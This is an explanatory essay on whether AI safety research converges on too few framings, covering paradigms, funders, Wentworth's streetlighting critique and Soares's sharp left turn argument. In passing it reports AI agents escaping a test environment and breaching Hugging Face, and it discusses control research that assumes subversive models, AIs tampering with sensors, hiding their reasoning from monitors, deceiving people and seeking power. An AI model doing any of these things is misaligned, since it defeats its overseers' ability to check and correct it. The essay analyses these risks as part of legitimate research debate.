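# Whether AI safety research is converging on too few framings, and how a wider range could be supported

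## What a research framing is, and how AI safety research is organised

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing large unintended harm. Much of it is technical. Researchers train models to follow instructions, test them for dangerous behaviour, study their internal workings, or try to prove theorems about how any intelligent system would act. A big part of this work is called alignment, which means trying to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. The field has grown quickly from a very small base, and for years some of its members have complained that it is narrower than it looks. They say too many researchers start from the same few assumptions about what advanced AI will be, and that work based on other assumptions goes undone. Other researchers think this concentration is sensible because the field has few people and little time.

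### Framings and agendas

A research framing is a set of assumptions about what the problem is, which systems to study and what would count as progress. A research agenda is a planned line of work within a framing. The distinction matters because a field can have dozens of agendas that all rely on the same few framings.

AI safety researchers with different skills, who often disagree, can still share a framing. Some use human feedback to train a model towards answers that people rate highly. Others try to work out which internal computations produce a language model's answers. Others write evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves in awkward situations. All of them study current models, and they all count it as progress when they learn something about a model or change it for the better. But current models are only some of the AI systems that someone could build, and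 nobody can observe or experiment on systems that do not exist yet. All three agendas could succeed if the first really dangerous AI resembles today's language models, but if it does not, they could all fail because they studied a different kind of system.

Researchers rarely write such assumptions down. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue whose compilers spent about two hours on each entry, tries to do it for them. Its largest entry is "iterative alignment", the repeated adjustment of a model's behaviour that occupies, by the compilers' rough estimate, more than 500 full-time equivalents (FTE, a count of workers in which two half-time people make one). The assumptions they list behind it include these:

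- language models do not seem very dangerous and might scale up to general intelligence;
- progress is mostly smooth, without sudden jumps;
- a model will not form a goal-seeking process of its own during training;
- a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice;
- a model learns concepts roughly like human ones.

This is the compilers' reconstruction, and many people who do the work would probably reject some of it. AI control, another agenda in the same catalogue, starts from nearly the opposite outlook. Its researchers suppose that early powerful systems are misaligned and actively trying to subvert safety measures, then ask how to get useful work out of them anyway. Optimists and pessimists can therefore study the same thing. The number of framings in the field depends on how finely one divides it, and critics and defenders do not always divide it the same way.

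### The main kinds of technical work

Prosaic alignment is work that assumes developers will build dangerous AI by extending current machine-learning methods. It includes training on human feedback, control, and most evaluations. The word "prosaic" refers to the assumption that building such AI requires no undiscovered principle of intelligence.

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes internally. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer these networks. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from before 2025, called this branch probably the most broadly respected direction in the field. Most interpretability research belongs to the prosaic framing, because the networks researchers can examine are the ones companies have already built.

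Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised reasoning agents. Its practitioners want results that hold however an AI is built. They ask, for example, what it means for a system to have a goal, or when an agent would let someone switch it off. Much of the work is clarifying concepts so that they can be used in proofs.

Researchers who study natural intelligence have backgrounds in neuroscience, evolutionary biology or economics. They examine brains, evolving populations and markets for patterns in goal-directed behaviour that might also apply to machines.

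### Paradigms, and what "pre-paradigmatic" means

People in AI safety often describe the state of their field in terms from Thomas Kuhn, whose 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* made "paradigm" a common word. *Paradigms and theory choice in AI* summarises Kuhn's idea of a paradigm as a body of key theories, tools and assumptions that governs progress in a discipline. A paradigm gives scientists their puzzles and the means of solving them. According to *Introduction: Kuhnian paradigms in AI*, scientists without a paradigm struggle towards "normal science", in which they run routine experiments within an overarching theory and do not worry every day about whether the theory is adequate. Normal science can continue long after doubts appear if its adherents ignore them. Eventually the failures pile up, and the resulting crisis may end with a new paradigm.

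Computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing work problems require, is an example of a field with a paradigm. Its researchers can usually tell what type of result a new paper contains, how to check it and where it fits in the field. Alignment researchers may first have to decide whether a new paper's subject is relevant to the alignment problem.

The word "pre-paradigmatic" roughly describes this situation. Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations, defines it in *Pre-paradigmatic* as lacking any generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods with which researchers make progress, but adds that researchers broadly agree on which cluster of phenomena a paradigm would have to explain. One participant in *Conversation about paradigms* did not know what other people meant by the word and noted that most of them seemed not to have read Kuhn. The participant no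 longer thought the goal was to acquire a paradigm, and instead wanted a field that could create one, find it inadequate and build another.

Kuhn's scheme is also contested as history, and it fits some AI safety research badly. In *Empirical vs mathematical joints of nature*, Alex and Elizabeth point out that agent foundations is more like mathematics than an empirical science, so it is unclear what a paradigm for it would be. They suggest that it might be enough to have a set of methods that people agree solve problems.

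Some people think AI safety research is too uniform, while others complain that it is split into competing schools, as one would expect of a pre-paradigmatic field. A commenter under the 2026 post *Let's fund weird AI safety projects* called alignment "hopelessly fractured" and asked for a large project to get agreement on its important questions, while allowing that some diversification is healthy. Both complaints can be true, because researchers can concentrate on the same language models without agreeing on what would make the next one safe.

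### Who employs, trains and pays the researchers

The largest AI companies run their own safety teams. According to Arb Research's list, Anthropic has groups for interpretability, control, evaluation and the character of its models, among others. OpenAI divides the work between teams for alignment, safety systems and preparedness for severe risks. Google DeepMind has teams for interpretability, oversight and loss of control, plus a more theoretical group on causal incentives. Safety staff make up less than 5% of the workforce at each of the five companies in Arb Research's comparison. A company team mostly studies its company's models, because it has ready access to them and the company is about to release them. This draws a lot of research towards current systems, regardless of anyone's philosophical views about the future of AI.

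Non-profits do a good deal of the AI safety work that outsiders hear about. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which developed much of the work on AI control, and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Redwood was then partly funded by a $36.6 million philanthropic grant made in November 2025.

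The British, American and Canadian governments, among others, have set up AI safety or security institutes. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that these institutes had to find hundreds of people with experience of technical governance, and that many came from non-profits, where they had learned the work through fellowships and programmes funded by philanthropists. University groups get their funding from a mixture of sources. Arb Research lists the MacArthur Foundation, the British and Canadian institutes, several companies and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving as funders of research on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

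Newcomers typically enter the field through a short series of programmes. BlueDot Impact offers introductory courses, ARENA teaches engineering skills, and MATS pairs fellows with established researchers who mentor them. Constellation, a research centre, runs the Astra Fellowship. A few programmes, such as Refine and PIBBSS, have tried to bring in people with different starting points. Because fellows learn from their mentors' current projects, this route into the field tends to produce more of the research that mentors already do, unless someone designs it to do otherwise.

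Funding for AI safety is clearly concentrated. Most of the money distributed by Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that discloses Coefficient as its own main funder, puts all donations to AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million. Coefficient alone gave more than $400 million in 2025, according to a figure it shared privately with 80,000 Hours, and it planned to give more than $1 billion in 2026. That plan is hard to reconcile with TNW's report that Coefficient expected to give $2 billion across all causes in 2026, about half of it to global health charities, because Coefficient also funds animal welfare and other work. The $1 billion is therefore better read as an intention than as an amount spent.

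Other funders include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whom Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names beside Moskovitz as a backer of research into whether advanced AI threatens humanity. Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* records that at the end of 2024 the Center for AI Safety was getting nothing from Open Philanthropy and had $1.1 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away much of Tallinn's money. That information is now old, but it shows that an organisation could survive one funder's refusal. Coefficient Giving itself has appealed for more donors, partly because Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, is not well placed to support some areas and organisations.

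### How the debate developed

Complaints before 2022 were about what newcomers read. Most had met the subject through Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* or the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and critics feared that people with the same intellectual background would make correlated mistakes. Some working researchers disputed this account, because they had come from machine learning and had joined the field despite disliking MIRI's approach.

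By 2022 the field had more organisations, and the complaint shifted from what people had read to what they worked on. That July, *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), by the AI safety company Conjecture, called for far more conceptual approaches than the field then had. Conjecture held that the available mentorship focused on a few existing directions and did little to stimulate new ones. Conceptual researchers need not oppose current machine learning. A comment on the post gave the example of Paul Christiano, who coined the term "prosaic alignment" but works mostly on concepts. Such calls reflect a broader policy of epistemic pluralism, the study of one question from several disciplines or sets of assumptions at once. A persistent objection is that if many capable people have independently settled on similar agendas, perhaps those agendas are the most promising. Critics doubt that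 these people reached their agendas independently.

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published *The Field of AI Alignment*, a "postmortem" that compared his colleagues to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is there. "Streetlighting" therefore means working on a problem because progress on it is easy to see, whether or not the problem matters most. One commenter partly blamed MIRI, which had pioneered agent foundations. When MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed.

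The amount of money that might go to AI safety research grew sharply in 2026. In February, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the promise of Anthropic's seven co-founders to donate 80% of their wealth at about $38 billion. After the company's stock-market listing later that year, the promise was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, although many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring. Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. The donors' wealth would then depend on the companies whose products the researchers examine, and TNW noted that a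 fall in AI share prices would also shrink the budget for scrutinising AI.

A funder with little money worries mostly about backing the wrong project, while one with a great deal of money can more easily pass over good work that nobody on its staff knows how to judge. That risk depends on the work's legibility, meaning how easily an outsider such as a funder can judge it before it is done. Limited staff time makes the problem worse. Coefficient's grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that capacity limits how much they give, and a single new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year.

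In April 2026 the funding platform Manifund offered a prize for essays on what systems could manage "the coming torrent of funding" (Austin, 2026, *Manifund Essay Prize*). It had planned three prizes across three topics but ended up with twelve winners (Manifund, *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*). *Regranting in 2026* argues for giving several individuals their own budgets to grant as they judge best, since any one grantmaker sees only part of the field. *We need unhobbled donors* calls for people willing to take early, risky bets before the large fortunes arrive, and *AI safety undervalues founders* calls for more incubators of new agendas. In the comments on *Let's fund weird AI safety projects*, one person warned that scattered efforts often achieve less than a targeted one, and another that strange projects could do harm if the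 world turns out to be safer than their backers think.

Three worries recur in this history. The first is that researchers and funders reward problems on which progress is easy to show, and neglect harder ones that matter more. The second is that future AI may differ so much from the designs now under study that today's methods will not work on it. The third is that the field shares assumptions about values and society that few of its members have examined. Defenders of the current focus reply that researchers can test their ideas only on existing systems, and that with few people and perhaps little time, spreading the effort much wider would be a mistake.

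## The claim that the field rewards problems on which progress is easy to show

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth assumes that most alignment researchers are streetlighting and asks how this happened. He says that proving it would take hundreds of pages, because he would have to answer every researcher's reasons for thinking their work matters. He refers doubters to some of his earlier posts and an essay by Nate Soares, and he apologises to the researchers for being unfair to them. The lack of proof matters because an explanation of how a field went wrong can sound convincing even if the field did not go wrong.

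### How Wentworth explains it

Wentworth's main explanation is that the field filters out newcomers who work on hard problems. He imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of support from a training programme or a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the report. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. After a few months Alice understands why ELK is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Or she carries on until she burns out or her funders notice that she has produced nothing. Bob has some toy results. Wentworth thinks they bring nobody closer to solving any problem that matters for human survival, but Bob can show them to people, so he stays and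 his funders keep paying him. Wentworth concludes that when this happens across a whole field, most of the people left in it will be working on easy problems.

Company leaders filter theories in a similar way. In Wentworth's hypothetical example, a chief executive called Sam wants to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and needs a safety strategy. He consults two thinkers called Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer believes that alignment is very difficult and that nobody should be racing. Paul's account, on a loose reading, sometimes permits a race. Sam adopts Paul's account, and the version that spreads through his company is friendlier to racing than anything Paul believes. This happens whether Sam is a cynic who wants political cover or is sincerely worried and bad at noticing his own rationalisations.

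Wentworth thinks filters are only part of the explanation, because he sees individual newcomers drift towards easy problems before anyone has filtered them. His third character, Carol, also starts on ELK. She notices that a capable AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide the problem and leave nothing to train against. She wonders whether anyone could solve ELK without trusting the sensors at all, but has no idea where to begin and returns to something easier within seconds. Wentworth calls this "flinching away", and he thinks the justification comes afterwards. Carol may add a simplifying assumption and claim the problem is impossible without it. She may say that an easier version is still useful, or that her work only has to help with near-term AI, which will then solve the rest. Most often, he thinks, she never considers whether the easier problem is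 worth working on, because her friends treat her work as useful.

Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. He says newcomers came mainly through student clubs run by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The clubs attracted ordinary science and engineering undergraduates from ordinary universities, and he does not think such students know enough to find a starting point on the hardest problems.

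### The case he points to

The essay he cites for his premise is more specific. In July 2022 Soares, of MIRI, went through about a dozen plans for making advanced AI safe and asked whether each dealt with what he calls the "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI system's abilities start to carry over to many new areas at once. Soares expects that whatever made the system behave well during training will not carry over with them. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but once people could reason well enough they invented birth control. Much of what humans can do also comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes, and an AI might similarly gain most of its abilities outside the training process meant to make it behave well.

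Most of the plans fail Soares's test. One is to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a system pointed at any goal through the turn, even a simple physical one like making as much diamond as possible, and that truth is much harder to specify than diamond. Another plan is to train a second system to read out what the first one knows, so that developers can catch deception early and train it away. Soares objects that the second system may stop understanding the first just when it matters. He compares it to a brain scanner that can decode an ape's vision but then has to interpret a mathematician's thoughts about topology.

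That second plan is a version of ELK, the problem Wentworth gave to Alice and Carol as an example of hard, important work. Soares lists it among the proposals that assume the hard part away. These views may be compatible, since a problem can be central even if a particular plan for solving it is not, and a researcher on the ELK project replied that ELK was never meant to deal with the sharp left turn. But the disagreement shows how much depends on who decides which problems are easy to show progress on.

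Interpretability is another example. Soares endorses it and thinks it gets a fair share of effort, though he doubts that its current goals are ambitious enough. Wentworth says the field has mostly gone astray, but he makes a large exception for interpretability. In the discussion under his own essay, he said that he did not really count it as prosaic work, and that he would have called it plausibly on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time left as he thought.

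Soares wrote most of his essay as dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers, and he admits that he probably misunderstood some of them and did not check with most. Several replied, including one who gave his view about a 20% chance of being right. Another agreed that the plans did little about a sharp left turn, but thought such a turn unlikely and was trying to solve alignment in the scenarios that seemed more likely. So much of the evidence for streetlighting rests on a forecast about how AI will develop that many of the researchers he criticizes do not share.

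Soares also argues for variety in a way that does not depend on his being right about any particular plan. He considers alignment a problem of normal difficulty that few people are working on, and he predicts "death by problem not assailed". He would feel much better if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas, even if he expected each one to fail. Suppose each agenda has a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, if the agendas are fully independent, but still only 2% if they all depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together.

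### An illustration with made-up numbers

In Wentworth's first story, the field can drift toward easy problems without anyone behaving badly. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, half working on hard problems and half on easy ones. Each year, funders renew funding for 40% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones. Newcomers replace the researchers who lose funding, and half of them choose each kind of problem.

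After one year, 20 of the 50 people on hard problems remain, along with 40 of the 50 on easy ones. The 40 newcomers split evenly, so the field now has 40 people on hard problems and 60 on easy ones. If H is the share working on hard problems, next year's share is 0.6H + 0.1, and over time the share settles at 25%. At that point, 15 people leave each group every year and 15 join it.

Assuming an even split among newcomers is generous. If newcomers instead chose in the same proportions as the researchers who train them, the share working on hard problems would fall towards zero.

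| Year | Share on hard problems if newcomers split evenly | Share on hard problems if newcomers copy the field |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 34% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 22% |
| 5 | 27% | 10% |
| Eventually | 25% | 0% |

Experienced researchers are even more concentrated on easy problems than the field as a whole. In the settled 25/75 field, about 40 people have won at least three renewals, and fewer than two of them work on hard problems. These veterans would normally mentor newcomers and advise funders. Even if they were all honest and believed in their work, a newcomer who asked around would still hear that the easy problems were the promising ones.

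The arithmetic doesn't show whether this is bad. If we relabel the hard problems "dead ends" and the easy ones "fruitful lines of research", the same numbers describe a healthy field that learns from its failures. Wentworth concedes that, on his own selection model, the easy things could turn out to be the right ones. The model explains why a majority would form around tractable work whether or not that work mattered, so the majority's existence is weak evidence that the work matters.

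A real case in Soares's essay shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. Stuart Armstrong's group had spent years studying how an AI should extend human values to new situations. The group concluded that philosophy, mathematics and modelling had taken it as far as they could, perhaps temporarily, and turned to experiments with image classifiers. In its benchmark, a program first sees faces with words on them, where the expression and the word always agree. It then sees pictures where they disagree, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, and has to recognise that either feature could have explained the original labels. Armstrong said the experiments had already improved the group's theoretical understanding. Soares was happy for people to try such tools, but did not see how they would help anyone aim a very capable system. Counting who stayed in the field and who left would not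 show whether the group was like Bob or had just learned something.

### Tractable work and poor work

When the forum LessWrong reviewed its posts from 2024, one reviewer gave *The Field of AI Alignment* a score of minus four. The reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. The reviewer accepted that streetlighting is sometimes a real problem and that companies have incentives to think alignment is easy, but read most of the essay as a complaint, by someone who likes physics-style theory, that the average researcher has different tastes.

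The tractability reply answers part of the argument. If Alice has no idea how to proceed on ELK, she probably should do something else, and technical governance may be an excellent use of her time. One commenter went further and doubted that she had "correctly" realised anything. Nobody has proved that ELK or debate cannot work, and people sometimes give up on an approach at the first serious obstacle. But the reply does not show that it is fine for everyone in a field to make Alice's choice. Each person's choice can be sensible and still leave nobody working on a problem, which is what worries Soares.

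The same reviewer agreed with Leo Gao that in many fields most work is bad, often predictably so, and a few people do good work anyway. Gao had compared Wentworth to the language and vision researchers who insisted that neural networks were only imitating understanding and that making them bigger was no progress towards intelligence. Those critics could point to plenty of shallow work, but they still missed what mattered. Wentworth answered that he could accept a field in which 90% of the work was bad, but he objected to the bad work being the most successful. Gao replied that this had been true of AI research too, since GPT-2 was unpopular with many academics, and the paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size and data, went almost unnoticed when it came out. If Gao is right about the history, popularity in a young field is a poor guide to whether work is good or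 bad. That weakens Wentworth's claim that bad selection pressures doom the field, but it hardly helps anyone defend the popular agendas on the ground that they are popular.

The Alice and Bob story leaves out the opposite mistake, perseveration, which means carrying on with a doomed approach or an irrelevant problem. A commenter guessed that it had done as much damage in alignment as streetlighting, citing agendas that leading researchers held in 2018 and that had made little progress since. Theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so most of them must be wrong. A researcher who ignores every sign of failure because the work is supposed to be hard has no protection against being one of them.

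### Whether researchers really flinch

The story about Carol is the weakest part of Wentworth's essay. Unlike his selection story, it requires knowing what a researcher is thinking. He says that if you argue a flinching researcher out of one rationalisation, they will promptly find another. Any defence of the work, good or bad, then fits the theory. One commenter called this armchair psychologising about opponents' cognitive deficits and said it was one of their least favourite kinds of post.

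The evidence for this claim is thin. Wentworth mentions a workshop where people had to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* by planning the whole solution in advance. Participants apparently kept making an assumption that simplified the puzzle, then declaring the puzzle impossible without it. Carol behaves the same way, but this does not show that safety researchers choose their agendas like that. One commenter doubted that they often do, since people in the field get credit for pointing out new difficulties. This commenter thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the big problem. Another person, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety, found most of them doing comfortable, tractable things. Both were judging their own acquaintances by their own idea of good work.

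Wentworth made a more careful version of the charge in the same discussion. He said that when he tells people their approach cannot solve alignment, they usually do not deny it but say the work is valuable anyway, perhaps as one part of a larger solution. He thinks producing a useful part is much harder than it sounds, because it has to fit a solution that nobody has designed yet. This argument is about the research itself, and a researcher can answer it by describing the larger solution and showing where the part fits.

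Another reviewer rated the essay higher, at plus four, having found its accounts of streetlighting, flinching and the recruitment pipeline insightful on a second reading. This reviewer didn't go above plus four because of an objection that applies to both Wentworth and many of the people he criticizes. The reviewer argued that people with well-developed curiosity and taste can do great alignment work without setting out to solve "the problem", and that it may be a mistake to think of the field as attacking one big problem when it could be trying to build a deep scientific understanding.

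### Recruiting physicists

Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past the doctorate, though he does not insist on the degree. He says physicists tend to see ways into the hard problems once they understand them, so they don't avoid the problems or leave for lack of results. In the comments, he explained that he values physicists less for raw intelligence than for how much applied mathematics they know, because people usually start on a hard problem by spotting an analogy and borrowing tools from it.

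His account of who was entering the field did not match figures from the MATS training programme. Someone from MATS commented in the discussion that undergraduates made up only about 20% of fellows in the previous four or so rounds, and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. Student groups were the sixth-largest source of applicants in the latest round, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. These figures date from around the end of 2024 and do not fully refute him, since someone who applies after a friend's recommendation may have first heard of AI safety in a student club years earlier. But they make it hard to blame the field's choice of problems on large numbers of undergraduates.

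The evidence that physicists would do better is also weak. Wentworth was thinking of the people he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, but people who travel to such a conference have already decided that they like the hard problems. Physicists who tried alignment and gave up would not have been there.

One commenter thought that the field had already run the experiment, with poor results. The commenter's first example was Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist from the University of Texas who went to work at OpenAI. In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) told an audience to start where they could make progress, whatever their worry about AI. He argued that a science generally needs either data or a clear mathematical theory, so that researchers have some external way to find out when they are wrong, and that alignment had until very recently had neither. His list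 of promising topics included watermarking text written by GPT models so that people could identify it later. Wentworth would probably see this as a very able researcher choosing problems because progress on them is easy. But Aaronson had a principled reason for his choice, and he was strong in mathematics.

The commenter's second example was an attempt in France to recruit mathematics olympiad medallists and students from a top university. The people who did well in the long run were those who already cared about the problem, reasoned carefully and put their work online, rather than the most brilliant students. The commenter expected the objection that the students were too young, but considered even this small experience much better evidence than Wentworth's speculation. It may be better evidence, but one computer scientist and one batch of students are not enough to establish what a hundred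 physicists would do.

In the made-up example above, if renewal rates stay at 40% and 80%, keeping the field evenly divided would require three out of every four newcomers to start on hard problems. Raising the renewal rate for hard problems to 80% would have the same effect with no change in recruitment. Physicists would help if they made more progress and so stayed longer. But if existing funders and mentors could not recognise that progress, the physicists would be as likely to leave as Alice.

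This is presumably why Wentworth also wants them to form a community mostly separate from the current field, where colleagues would reward progress on the core problems. MIRI is a discouraging precedent. One commenter was grateful for its past support and considers its broad aims essential to any serious approach, but criticized it for being something of an echo chamber and paying too little attention to earlier research. A separate community can protect people who have no results yet because their problem is hard, but it will protect people who are wrong just as well. It would therefore need some version of Aaronson's external check, such as theorems that outsiders can verify or predictions about existing models.

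Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped to organise ILIAD, objected to having the conference drawn into what he saw as a culture war. He believes that mathematical work on alignment is neglected and may be crucial. He also finds much of the mainstream research exciting, including work on debate, and thinks that frightening demonstrations of model behaviour have probably influenced policy more than long conceptual essays. He thought blanket dismissal of the mainstream was unfair and uninformed, and feared it would antagonise people and make theoretical research harder to advocate. One reply to him offered a better argument for theory than Wentworth's. It accepted that prosaic research is valuable but pointed out that far more people already do it, so an additional researcher may still achieve more by working on the foundations.

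## The claim that future AI may differ from the designs now being studied

The AI systems that most worry alignment theorists and people who experiment on language models do not exist yet, so both groups have to study substitutes and hope their findings carry over. Critics complain that too many of these researchers have picked the same substitute, today's language models.

### Studying systems that nobody has built

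Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS to bring people from other disciplines into AI safety, uses the term "epistemic access" for the problem of studying AI systems that do not yet exist. In *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she explains that scientists need to check their hypotheses against the thing itself, and engineers need to try something, watch it fail and try again. Neither is possible before the system exists, and afterwards trial and error might be too dangerous.

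Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, separates the difficulty of lacking direct access to the systems being studied from the difficulty of recovering from mistakes. Many respectable sciences face the first difficulty. Geologists and archaeologists, for example, cannot rerun the past. Alignment researchers could wait for dangerous systems to arrive and study them then, but only if people could recover from their early mistakes. The Apollo engineers could recover from theirs. Engines blew up and metal sheets warped in their tests, and they kept fixing things until the rocket held together. An AI system that changed the world on a large scale, with nobody able to interrupt it, might not allow a second attempt. Shimi concludes that researchers must either solve the problem before anyone runs such a system or find good reasons to think that experimenting with it is safe.

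His argument applies to failures that nobody can undo, but many AI failures are not like that. After the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, OpenAI could still bring in outsiders to investigate, so the failure produced evidence. The disagreement is about whether a catastrophic failure would come after many such warnings or hardly any. That depends on how abruptly the danger rises as systems improve, which researchers cannot observe in advance.

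Access to AI systems is also a matter of degree, since a researcher with a complete copy of a neural network can still be wrong about what it does. *The space of systems and the space of maps*, by Jan Kulveit, Rose Hadshar and colleagues, points out that people interpret even existing systems through their own theories, past experience and cultural biases, and often don't understand the complex behaviour they observe.

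### The space of possible designs

Researchers often discuss this problem by imagining a space of all the intelligent systems anyone could build, with similar systems close together. The idea predates AI safety research. In 1984 Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and computer scientist, published a paper, quoted at length in Ball (2022), on the structure of the space of possible minds. Sloman wanted people to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He proposed listing what different systems, from thermostats to apes, can and can't do, and then working out what gives each its abilities. He expected the space to have many sharp divisions and "not two but many extremes". He later added a second space, of the requirements a system might have to meet, because a design that suits one set of requirements may be hopeless for another.

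Sloman told Ball that he thought the paper had been largely ignored. Ball disagrees, saying several leading AI researchers credit it with a catalytic effect. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan is one admirer. His *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) takes its title phrase from Sloman and includes in that space extraterrestrial minds and kinds of biological intelligence that could have evolved but never did.

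Yudkowsky's essay of June 2008, which MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General* put up for new discussion, advises readers to distrust any claim that all minds do something or that no mind does it. He compares the word "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. In his diagram, all human minds occupy a tiny dot because people share one brain architecture, and artificial minds could be almost anywhere else. He considers only minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, which still allows on the order of 2^1,000,000,000,000 designs. Each design is a chance for a claim about all minds to be false, and for a claim that at least one mind does something to be true.

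This argument counts against confident predictions of any kind. It applies equally to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent AI will be kind and the claim that any such AI will seek power. The huge number of possible designs also exaggerates the variety in how minds behave. One reader of the original essay objected that two programs can work differently inside and still turn the same inputs into the same outputs, so there are far more designs than minds that behave differently.

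Ammann describes a space of intelligent behaviour and deliberately defines "intelligent" loosely. The space includes cells that build an organism and economies that allocate goods, because both seem to get complicated work done. She worries that starting from human ideas of intelligence would make researchers miss the least human parts of an AI system. People evolved to notice events on certain scales of time and space, and an AI might do important things on other scales.

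Kulveit, Hadshar and colleagues add a second space, made up of maps. A map is any way of thinking about part of the space of systems, such as a description of how one model was trained, an ethnographer's study of a village, or the theory of evolution. In their view, alignment research usually applies a map made for one region to another that might contain dangerous future AI. They want maps to be general, precise, accurate and useful, but these qualities conflict. Information theory, for example, covers an enormous range of systems but offers very little help in making any of them safe, while a detailed account of one language model may not apply at all to the next.

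Two researchers who seem to disagree about AI may be describing the same kind of system in different ways, or talking about different kinds of system. Some disputes over streetlighting seem to be the second case. Soares and the researchers who answered him were often judging the same plan with different future systems in mind.

### Three ways of exploring the space

Ammann sorts alignment research by how researchers cope with their lack of access to future AI systems. She says this is only one way to divide the field, and that some agendas mix her categories.

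In the most common approach, researchers train models, look for unsafe behaviour and try out fixes. This lets them study the systems that present machine-learning methods can produce, and a little beyond. Each finding will apply to future systems only if they resemble current ones in the respects on which it depends. A method for monitoring a model's written reasoning, for example, needs future models to write out their reasoning honestly. It might still work on models with a completely different internal design, but it would fail if a new design let models do the same reasoning without writing it down, even if they otherwise looked familiar. How often methods keep working after such changes is an empirical question, on which there is separate evidence.

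Tinkering can also mislead researchers about the systems they study. Ammann notes that a test for deception or long-term planning needs a good account of what those terms mean for an AI system, and such accounts are hard to write. A researcher with a vague account may misread a clear experimental result.

Another approach is to study idealised agents. Theorists imagine an agent that has consistent preferences and makes the best possible use of its evidence, then work out how it would behave. Early writers on AI risk used this approach to argue that agents with very different final goals would all have reasons to gain power. Theorists have to assume either that AI will come close to this ideal as it becomes more capable, or that the ideal is a good first model which later work can make more realistic. The second assumption is easier to defend, since scientists often start with simplified models,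 but it only helps if somebody does the later work.

AIXI illustrates how findings about one design may not apply to another. It is a mathematical agent, devised by Marcus Hutter, with unlimited computing power, so no real computer could run it. Yudkowsky suggested in his 2008 essay that AIXI was rather stupid for a mind of infinite power, because it couldn't even recognise itself in a mirror. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked whether he had proved this, and said that in his experience people's intuitions about such machines were very often wrong. Even a proof of what AIXI would do would not settle whether a system that runs on real hardware and relies on approximations would do the same.

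Ammann prefers to study intelligence in nature. Brains, ecosystems, markets and developing embryos already exist, so scientists can observe them and sometimes experiment on them. This approach assumes that similar principles govern intelligent behaviour in systems of any material or size. One project connected with PIBBSS started from the history of temperature. People were once unsure whether temperature was one thing or several, and eventually learned to measure it. Perhaps agency, the capacity to act towards goals, is also a single thing that people could measure in a cell, a company or a machine.

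The patterns found by studying living systems may be particular to life on Earth, in which case we can learn little about machines from them. Even if AI shares the same principles, translating them is difficult. Some PIBBSS fellows tried to apply ecology to groups of interacting language models. Ecologists study species that compete for space and resources, but it was unclear what would count as space or resources for systems that exchange text. When asked for findings from work on interacting systems, Ammann said the work was at an early stage and that she had not yet seen results that drastically changed her mind. Her interview is now old as a report on progress, but it is still a reason to doubt that studying an animal will teach us about AI just because we can observe it.

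### Using evolution as a map of machine learning

The most familiar analogy that researchers have drawn from nature is with evolution. Soares used it to argue that good behaviour in training might not last. It also supports a more basic prediction, that a trained system may acquire goals other than the one its developers trained it on.

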